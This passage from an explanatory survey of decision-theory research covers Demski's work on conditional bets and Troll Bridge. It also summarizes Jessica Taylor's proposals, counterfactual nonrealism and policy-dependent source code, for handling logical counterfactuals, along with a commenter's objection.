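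Demski wanted bets that give refunds in this way but don't automatically lose their value when someone proves that the action leads to disaster. This would mean giving up P(o and a)/P(a) as the definition of conditional probability. Eisenstat came to accept the Dutch book argument, and Demski thought the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", apart from working out the mathematics. But Demski hadn't yet built a theory that did what he wanted, and he listed many open questions. In the comments, a researcher suggested studying Troll Bridge with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which hypotheses can describe the world incompletely, but didn't know what the result would be.

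### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor questions whether there are logical counterfactuals to formalize. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) describes a robot that learns its own source code, takes action X, and later simulates the code and finds that it outputs X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken action Y. Making sense of that feeling seems to require a world in which the same code outputs Y, but such a world contradicts itself. Taylor offers two ways to avoid this contradiction.

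According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. While the robot was deciding, it didn't know what it would do, so it could choose between actions by comparing their ordinary implications. Once it knows what it did, the implications from the other action are true only because their premise is false. Taylor counts proof-based UDT as basically this approach, so a nonrealist can accept the rule without claiming that it describes what would have happened. The drawback is that judgements about actions depend on who is making them. An agent with more computing power may already know what another agent will do, so it can't evaluate that agent's options in the same way.

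Taylor had come to prefer a second approach, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, and it would have seen that code when it looked. The imagined world is consistent, but it differs from ours further back in time, since the programmers must have written different code. The approach also removes the usual source of spurious proofs, because a proof that this code outputs X no longer shows that "the robot takes Y" is impossible. The agent therefore doesn't need the chicken rule.

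A commenter objected that these worlds could be too different from ours to guide a choice. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. A world in which its code goes right despite that experience might be a very unusual one, where going right yields 100. The robot could then go right because of a payoff that exists only in that unusual world. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine the code of a perfect maximizer picking the worse option. If the robot goes right, it is more natural to conclude that it was never a perfect maximizer. The commenter found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in such cases. Taylor agreed that the theory wasn't worked out, and said that some ways of imagining different code could still fall into the troll's trap.
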